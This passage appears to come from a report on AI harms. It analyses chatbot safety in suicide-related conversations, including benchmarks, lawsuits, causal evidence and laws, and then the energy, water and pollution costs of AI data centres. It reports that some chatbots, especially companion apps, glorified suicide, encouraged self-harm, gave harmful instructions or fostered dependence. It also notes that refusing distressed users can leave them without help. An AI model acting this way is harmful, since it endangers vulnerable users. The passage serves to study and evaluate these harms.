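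### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belonged to more than one group.

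OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates. Suppose the true share is 0.15 per cent, and a detector finds all of these users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 others. It would report 0.25 per cent, and two-fifths of the people it flagged would be false alarms. A less sensitive detector could instead miss people who hint at their plans. Whatever the exact figure, it measures how many people bring their distress to ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in distress anyway.

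OpenAI published the estimates together with an update to GPT-5, and it measured the improvement in several ways:

| Measure for self-harm and suicide | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult test conversations | 91 per cent of replies complied with OpenAI's policy, up from 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5 |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
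| Estimate from real conversations | 65 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the policy |

The improvement is more credible because it appears in all three, but OpenAI chose the tests and wrote the policy. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The 9 per cent failure rate on the automated test does not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations likely to cause trouble. For real conversations, the company reported the reduction but not the failure rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still received a bad reply.

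### What outside tests have found

Early tests mostly used single questions. McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025). All three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six highest-risk questions, McBain told FOX 10 Phoenix. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that they were less consistent on intermediate-risk questions.

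The study measured whether a chatbot answered directly, not whether it answered well. One medium-risk question came from a person who was having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. Refusing a question about methods is a success, but refusing to answer this person could be a failure to help.

Chatbots usually do worse in longer exchanges. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, notes that many assessments confirm this and that AI companies have acknowledged it. The newer benchmarks therefore use a second language model to play a person in distress.

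The largest of these, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations, using 106 scenarios about teenagers that were written with 12 clinicians and expanded into 983 versions. Another model graded the replies against 22 criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the time by default, and 24.9 per cent when their instructions included the user's age range (13 to 17) and guidance on protecting teenagers. A chatbot was counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these figures are higher than the chance that an individual conversation goes wrong.

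The instructions helped most with emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54 to 15 per cent. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time. Responding to a hint about suicide requires a model to work out what the teenager means, which is harder than following a rule to avoid romance or dependence.

Mock and colleagues could also copy a conversation and continue it from a chosen point with different replies. When the simulated teenager refused outside help instead of accepting it, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points by default, but by only 1.6 points with the added instructions. Because the conversations were identical up to that reply, this is good evidence that the reply affected the chatbot's behaviour. It also suggests that chatbots can be least reliable with people who resist help.

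The second large benchmark, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), compares finished products. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, invented six people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, and simulated conversations in which each either had suicidal thoughts or was planning suicide. They ran 120 conversations of 20 turns with each of eight chatbots and used a grading model to check for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

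| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps often responded without judging, but their crisis referral rate was 5.4 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the general-purpose models. When the invented person was planning suicide, the companion apps glorified or normalised suicide, pushed the person towards action, or gave harmful instructions in 71 per cent of conversations.

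Chatbots that recognised the danger did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of conversations yet was among the most harmful chatbots. Mock and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning that some models write before replying. Replies failed 66 per cent of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58 per cent when it identified the risk but did not plan everything required, and 14 per cent when the plan was complete. Easier cases may explain part of the difference, but a developer who tested only for recognition would miss many failures.

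Both studies used software to grade the replies, so their results are only as reliable as the grader. The grader used by Mock and colleagues agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91 per cent of comparisons, but most of those comparisons concerned whether a criterion was relevant. Agreement on the quality of the replies was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Liao and colleagues had six experts review their definitions, but not the grader's ratings of the conversations. Their grader was an OpenAI model, which might have biased the ratings towards GPT-5.5, although it rated Claude as safer.

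The simulated users are another weakness. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were in VERA-MH, another suicide-risk benchmark. The large differences between products in the table are probably real, because every chatbot talked to the same simulated users. But the percentages are a poor estimate of how often real users receive harmful replies.

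### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbots caused his death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

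Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died. They allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach" and isolated him from people who loved him. In its court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the chatbot's behaviour could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another.

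*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a group of lawsuits that California has brought together in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o was a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them. The group began with 12 cases, including five wrongful-death claims for people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July 2026, there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years.

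The plaintiffs include a user as well as bereaved relatives. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A separate case in federal court concerns harm to another person as well as self-harm. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Seeborg refused to pause it while the Californian cases continue, partly because a company may know about one of these risks and not the other. A company's knowledge matters when a plaintiff claims that it failed to warn people.

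In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that the 15-year-old had no history of mental illness and that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. It adds that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

US states have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite suicide among several harms and accuse OpenAI of designing models to make users dependent. A claim of deception depends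 largely on whether the company's statements were true, so the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Would the deaths have happened anyway?

About 9 in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had the same rate, and the chatbot had no effect on it, the expected number of deaths would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

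or about 2,000 a week. The true number could be quite different, because users are not a random sample of humanity. But even if it were half as large, many people would die by suicide soon after using a chatbot that did them no harm.

Some of them would also have discussed suicide with ChatGPT. If only one in 20 did, there would be 5,400 such conversation histories a year. Fifty lawsuits, or even 500, therefore cannot show that ChatGPT has raised the suicide rate, or that it is safe. If it increased or decreased suicides by 1 per cent, the number of deaths would change by 1,080 a year, which would be hard to see because the uncertainty about the expected number is much larger. A rate that rounds to 9 could be anywhere between 8.5 and 9.5, which corresponds to 102,000 to 114,000 deaths.

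Transcripts can prove that a chatbot encouraged someone, and they sometimes make a causal link much more likely in an individual case. Suppose a woman writes that she has decided to call her sister, the chatbot persuades her not to, and she dies that night. That transcript would be far stronger evidence of a causal link than a helpline message sent a month before a death. The absence of another known cause, as alleged in the Habib case, is weaker evidence, because relatives and police often do not know what someone was going through.

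Lawyers and journalists also mostly see transcripts of conversations that ended badly. Researchers would learn more by comparing these with the same chatbot's conversations with similar people who survived. If the chatbot had encouraged self-harm much more often among those who died, its encouragement would be a plausible cause of the deaths, though people closer to suicide might also steer a chatbot towards such replies.

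A cohort study would follow heavy users of chatbots and other people over time. The main problem is that distressed people may use chatbots more. In this invented example, chatbots have no effect at all:

| | Heavy users | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share with depression | 45% | 7% |
| Suicides per 100,000 people with depression | 60 | 60 |
| Suicides per 100,000 people without depression | 5 | 5 |
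| Suicides per 100,000 overall | 30 | 9 |

Heavy chatbot users die by suicide at more than three times the rate of other people, only because more of them were already depressed. Researchers can compare people with similar medical histories, but records rarely include everything that led someone to use a chatbot. Suicide is also rare. If the starting rate is 9 per 100,000, researchers would need to follow nearly 5 million people in each group for a year to detect a 20 per cent increase reliably. They would need fewer people to study suicide attempts or emergency visits, which are more common.

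Introducing safeguards for some users before others could give better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, and that it previewed other changes for the next 120 days. If a company with 1.2 billion users introduced such a safeguard for a random half of them one month before the rest, about 4,500 suicides would be expected in each half during that month, enough to detect a difference of around 6 per cent. Random assignment would remove the problem in the table, because both halves would include about the same share of depressed people.

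To count deaths, however, researchers would have to link accounts to death records. Many users would consider this a serious invasion of privacy, and many countries' records would not allow it. Withholding a safeguard known to save lives would also be unethical. A staggered introduction is easier to defend when the company cannot reach everyone at once or does not know which of two safeguards works better.

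Such studies take time, and companies hold most of the data. The Future Society reports that several participants at its London session thought the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence could mean that nobody ever addresses these harms.

### Can chatbots prevent suicides?

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent reported that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve attention, but the survey had no comparison group and reached only people who were still using the app, so it missed anyone the app had driven away and anyone who had died. The lawsuits are biased in the opposite direction, because people rarely sue over conversations that helped them.

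The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Because assignment was random, Therabot probably caused much of the difference. But the researchers measured symptoms rather than suicides, and staff supervised the conversations, whereas most people use chatbots without supervision.

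There are also good reasons to expect general-purpose chatbots to have some benefit. They are available when clinics are closed, and teenagers may tell them things they would hide from a doctor who might inform their parents. Mock and colleagues cite a finding that nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice. If developers made chatbots end every conversation about suicide, some of these people might turn to a human, but others might tell nobody. No study yet shows whether general-purpose chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

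### A rate, a death or a standard of conduct?

A regulator could limit the rate of harm, for example to one additional suicide a year per 10 million users. A rate suits a product with very many users, and the regulator could subtract the deaths that the chatbot prevents. For ChatGPT, this limit would allow 120 additional deaths a year. But that is about 0.1 per cent of the suicides expected among its users, which is far too small a change for any of the studies above to detect, so the regulator could not enforce the limit.

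Another option is to treat any preventable death as intolerable. Many bereaved families would accept no other limit, and it would stop a company from dismissing a death as statistically insignificant. However, almost any death can look preventable in hindsight. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to turn away everyone in distress, including people they could have helped. It works better as a reason to investigate a product than to withdraw it. After a death, independent experts could read the conversations and find out which safeguard failed.

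A standard of conduct would instead specify what a chatbot must and must not do, like the ban proposed at the London session, so nobody would have to prove what caused a death. But a chatbot could comply without helping anyone, for instance by repeating a helpline number. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is, though they may agree more easily about the worst ones. At least five of the six experts Liao and colleagues consulted accepted the definitions of glorifying suicide, pushing a user towards harmful action and giving harmful instructions.

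For now, the chatbot's conduct is the most practical basis for a limit, because it is the only one a regulator can observe directly. The regulator should tolerate almost no active encouragement of self-harm. It would have to allow more missed warning signs, because a chatbot that treated every sad remark as an emergency would soon lose the trust of people who need it.

### Laws now in force

California adopted this approach in SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines these chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may also cover some general-purpose assistants. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis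 service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They still have to show that the violation caused their injury.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day even if no one has been injured. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, although the rule may not cover a chatbot that people only confide in.

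From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting distress, or that it was sending helpline numbers to people who did not need them.

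## Environmental harm

A chatbot's environmental harm can begin months before its release, unlike harms that depend on people using it, such as encouraging self-harm. Making chips and building data centres cause pollution, and training a large model can take as much electricity as a small town. Developers can measure or forecast much of this impact. After release, electricity use, pollution from power stations, and the strain on local water supplies and power grids grow with demand for the model.

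### Emissions before release

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy used in the final training run of Grok 4, a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), with a year's energy use in a town of 4,000 Americans. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at three developers for which the research group Epoch AI has estimates. The rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released, so a regulator who metered only the final run would miss most of the electricity used in development.

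Hardware can account for more emissions than electricity, depending on how a company counts them. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, lists 9.0 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 from capital goods, which are mainly servers, networking equipment and buildings. Purchased energy caused 2.8 million tonnes after Alphabet deducted its purchases of clean energy. (Both figures are in carbon dioxide equivalent, which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.) Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total emissions rose by 18 per cent in 2025, its largest reported annual increase, mostly because of AI hardware manufacturing.

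Assigning the emissions from manufacturing hardware to a particular model requires assumptions. A server may run dozens of models during its life, and someone has to decide what share of its manufacturing emissions to assign to each. The data are also poor. Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on a study of the French developer Mistral AI, found that hardware accounted for a significant share of the total footprint but that limited data made that share hard to measure precisely.

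### From one prompt to a total

To estimate the emissions from a model in use, an analyst calculates

emissions = number of prompts × energy per prompt × carbon intensity of the electricity + a share of the hardware

where carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas released for each kilowatt-hour (kWh). The result depends heavily on the system boundary, which is the analyst's choice of what to include.

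*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports the energy used by the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, which is closer to what many benchmarks do, would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, external networks and users' own devices.

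For carbon intensity, Elsworth and colleagues used 94 grams per kWh, which gives Google credit for the clean energy it buys under contract. The average for the grids that supply its data centres was 345 grams. For data centres that burn gas on site, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes 640 grams. The same 0.24 Wh prompt therefore has very different footprints, here including the 0.01 grams that Google adds mainly for hardware:

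| Source of the electricity | Grams per kWh | Grams per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's grids, after clean-energy purchases | 94 | 0.03 |
| Google's grids, without that credit | 345 | 0.09 |
| Gas turbines on site | 640 | 0.16 |

A reasonable argument for giving credit for renewable purchases is that a long-term contract can pay for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. But Alphabet matches its renewable purchases to its consumption over a year, so solar power bought on a June afternoon can offset gas burned on a December night. In North America, the credit reduces the emissions Alphabet reports for purchased energy from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million.

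Water estimates vary even more. Elsworth and colleagues estimated 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or about five drops, by multiplying the energy used by Google's machines by the 1.15 litres of water that its data centres consume per kWh, mostly through evaporation. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) explains that this leaves out the water that power plants use. *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* (Free Press Journal) cites a UN report's figure of 29 millilitres for a text prompt, more than 100 times as much as the Google estimate.

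Neither number shows whether anyone goes short of water, because that depends on where the data centre is. Google plans to use air cooling for new data centres in the driest places. Air cooling protects the local water supply but can use more electricity, so reducing one kind of harm may increase another.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which used a wider boundary, reports 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. That is 38 times Google's emissions figure and about 170 times its water figure. Mistral included the manufacture of hardware and used the carbon intensity of local grids. Counting Google's electricity the same way would reduce the emissions gap to a factor of about 12. The rest could come from differences in the models, reply length, hardware or boundary, so the two figures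 do not show which chatbot is cleaner.

Running a popular AI product soon produces more emissions than training its model. Mistral put the total for training its Large 2 model and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water. At 1.14 grams of emissions per reply, a product giving 2.5 billion replies a day would emit as much in about a week.

Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google describes this as a comparison between two points in time and warns that the figure may change as models and users' behaviour do. In July 2026, Ostrovsky gave a newer estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

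### Why the median prompt is misleading

Suppose that people send 2.5 billion prompts a day, a hypothetical number, and that each uses 0.24 Wh. The total is

0.24 Wh × 2,500,000,000 × 365 ≈ 0.22 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The prompts would account for about 0.05 per cent of that. The median prompt's energy use is not enough to show that AI's total use is trivial, because data centres also train models, make videos and run AI agents. They also do a great deal of computing that has nothing to do with AI.

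A median is also unaffected by how large the largest values are. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would have distorted the average. They ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. This is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but multiplying the figure by the number of prompts does not give Google's total energy use.

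Agents make the problem much worse. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts used about 170 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or about 600 times as much as Google's median prompt. He took the token counts from his logs but had to estimate the energy per token, so the true total could be from 70 to 330 kWh. He is also a heavy user, so the result does not represent most people's use.

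If just 1 per cent of the 2.5 billion daily prompts were like his, the total would change completely:

| | Prompts per day | Energy per prompt | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 2,475 million | 0.24 Wh | 0.22 TWh |
| Agent prompts | 25 million | 150 Wh | 1.37 TWh |

The median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 1.74 Wh, and 1 per cent of the prompts would use 86 per cent of the energy.

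*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the energy of an agent's task:

energy = (model calls + tool calls × weight of each tool call) × energy of one model call

If a tool call used a tenth of the energy of a model call, a task with 12 model calls and 10 tool calls would use 13 times the energy of one model call. Hausfather's prompts also led to about 12 model calls each, but each prompt used 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt because the calls were much larger. An agent rereads its previous work at every step, and this rereading made up about 96 per cent of his tokens. Multiplying the number of calls by the energy of an ordinary chat prompt would therefore have missed most of his energy use.

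Direct measurements support this. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 programming tasks, with a medium-sized open model on a server. An average task took 0.83 kWh, about 3,500 times as much as Google's median prompt. The server worked on one task at a time, whereas companies save energy by processing many requests together. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token of output as the same server did when busy with ordinary chats. Even if a company eliminated that difference, a task would still use about 13 Wh, more than 50 times as much as the median prompt. Readings from the AI chips alone missed 41 to 45 per cent of the server's energy use.

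When a model reasoned at length before answering problems from a mathematics competition, the energy used per problem rose from about 50 to 87 Wh. This was mainly because the model wrote 75 per cent more tokens, as the energy per token hardly changed.

### Efficiency and rebound

The IEA reports that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Both could be true if people requested about 15 times as many comparable tasks, or if the number of tasks grew less but they became more demanding.

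Rebound is the part of this growth that efficiency causes. When a query becomes cheaper, a company can offer it free, add it to every search or let an agent make hundreds of queries for one request. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hausfather sees this in AI chips, whose energy efficiency has improved 150-fold since 2016 while AI's energy use has kept rising. This is good evidence that efficiency has not been enough to reduce total energy use, but weaker evidence of rebound, because models also became more useful, and people might have used them more even if the energy per query had stayed the same.

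Forecasters have predicted data centres' total electricity use reasonably well so far, though one year is a short test. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, and the 2026 update projects 950 TWh, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA thinks shortages of chips and power equipment make much faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that demand could be higher after 2030 if energy-intensive uses spread quickly.

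The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be only around 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. The harm is modest globally, but it can be much more serious for people who live next to a power plant.

### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power station releases it, but nitrogen dioxide mainly affects people nearby and can aggravate respiratory diseases. When xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, it installed gas turbines to get power quickly. Ostrovsky reports that researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed the air for *TIME* in 2025 and found that nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighbourhoods rose sharply after the turbines arrived.

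The timing suggests that the turbines were responsible, although traffic, weather and other industry also affect nitrogen dioxide. Researchers could strengthen the evidence by comparing nitrogen dioxide levels upwind and downwind of the site, and on days when the turbines ran and days when they did not. These comparisons make the turbines' effect on pollution easier to study than a chatbot's effect on suicide. But the increase in pollution does not show how many people became ill.

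The larger legal dispute concerns Colossus 2 and the turbines that power it, just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports the NAACP's allegation that xAI and a subsidiary built and ran 27 turbines without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, cites emails in which regulators put the number at 59. About 94 per cent of the people living on the Tennessee side within five miles of the site are Black.

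Each year, the facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). Residents' exposure also depends on the wind, the height of the exhausts and how far away they live.

The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed on constitutional grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October, she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. To try to pause the case, xAI told an appeals court that the US military relies on its Grok models for targeting.

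More sites may face the same dispute. Data centres often wait years for a grid connection, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply them by 2030, mostly in the United States. Reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters' concerns included water, electricity, noise and land use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, interprets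 the results as a sign of anger about utility bills and pollution, and as a continuation of campaigns that Black environmental organisers have run for years.

These votes show what many residents would not accept, but they do not measure harm. They were also held mostly in places where someone already opposed data centres strongly enough to put the question on the ballot. Opposition extends beyond those places, though. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

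The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites research showing that states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. If a grid has spare capacity, it can spread its fixed costs over more sales. If it has to build new lines and power stations, other customers may pay part of the cost. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts blame poor forecasts by the grid operator instead.

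### Can a single model cross an environmental limit?

The 25-megawatt limit is a clear threshold, but it applies to a building. A data centre running at that limit all year would use 0.22 TWh, the same as a year of the 2.5 billion ordinary daily prompts in the earlier example. A chatbot used around the world could therefore, in theory, answer all its ordinary text prompts from a site that these four communities would allow.

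A limit on a single model would make little sense as a climate measure. The IEA's projection implies that data centres now emit about 175 million tonnes a year. Mistral's total for Large 2, 20,400 tonnes, is about 1/8,600 of that, and larger models would have to emit vastly more to matter on their own. Withdrawing a model might not save much energy either, because as long as chips are scarce, its owner would probably use them to run something else.

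This may help explain why environmental harm fitted poorly into the 2025 Berkeley recommendations, which left it out of scope. Raman and colleagues wrote mainly about models and the companies that develop them, because one large model is often central to many products. Environmental harm often centres on a site instead. They did suggest life-cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal and can include the factories and power stations that a test of the model would miss.

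An environmental limit comes closest to applying to a single model when a company builds a site to train it. xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, so a regulator could have prevented some of the pollution by requiring cleaner turbines before training began. Blocking Grok 4's release afterwards would not have removed any of the pollution. For harm that occurs before release, the useful time for a threshold is therefore when the company applies to build or power the data centre.

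Site limits work best for air pollution, noise and water, because inspectors can measure these and know who is responsible. But if one town turns a company away, the company can build in another with weaker rules. Regional limits suit electricity grids better, since ten data centres might each be acceptable alone but overload a grid together. For carbon, the natural choice is to limit the total emissions of each company or of the whole industry. A company limit would have to cover rented servers and the manufacture of hardware, or the company could meet it by moving emissions to its suppliers.

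Measuring each model's energy use could still help customers choose between models. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests measuring energy per successful task, which would count the energy an agent wastes on failed attempts. The review also says that agents' energy use "remains largely unexplored". Because greater efficiency can increase use, a good score would not guarantee lower total energy use.

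### Do the benefits offset the damage?

Optimists argue that AI could save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as better control of industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says that nine of its products helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. That would be more than twice Alphabet's emissions, which were about 19 million tonnes after clean-energy purchases.

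The IEA's figure is an estimate of what could happen if energy companies and others overcame barriers such as a lack of digital skills. The agency also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel out the whole saving.

Google's figure depends on a comparison with what would have happened without its products, which nobody can observe. If a driver would have taken the shorter route anyway, the app did not reduce emissions. Ernst & Young's review covered Alphabet's own emissions but not these reductions. A city that works with Google might also count the same reduction in its own accounts.

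A more basic problem is that the environmental benefits and harms mostly come from different technologies. Google's nine products include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps and Waymo's self-driving cars. People could keep the thermostats without a chatbot, so the thermostats' savings do not justify the chatbot's electricity use. Ostrovsky likewise expects many of the potential savings to come from older kinds of machine learning, although language models could contribute by speeding up research. A developer claiming an offset for a language model would have to show what that model saved.

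An offset also works only for interchangeable harms. A tonne of carbon saved in Paris can compensate for a tonne released in Memphis, but not for air pollution that worsens a child's asthma in Memphis.

### What companies have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. If they do not know it, they can estimate it from the computing they used. Regulators can ask to see the documentation, but providers do not have to publish it. The Act exempts free and open-source models from this requirement unless they pose a systemic risk.

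This requirement is part of a list of information about how the provider developed the model, so it is most useful for assessing the energy used before release. The list does not cover water use, emissions from making hardware or pollution near a data centre. A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, but a site's total does not show how much each model contributed.

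Most of what outsiders know about individual models therefore comes from voluntary publications. In August 2026, Hausfather noted that Anthropic had published no figures for energy use per prompt or token. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh, but as Elsworth and colleagues point out, he did not explain what the figure included.

Mistral proposes that companies could be required to publish the environmental impact of training each model and the additional impact of each use. That would make models easier to compare if every company counted the same sources of impact. To calculate the total impact, regulators would also need to know how many tasks of each kind people request, and companies usually treat those figures as commercially sensitive.

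## Monitoring deployed models

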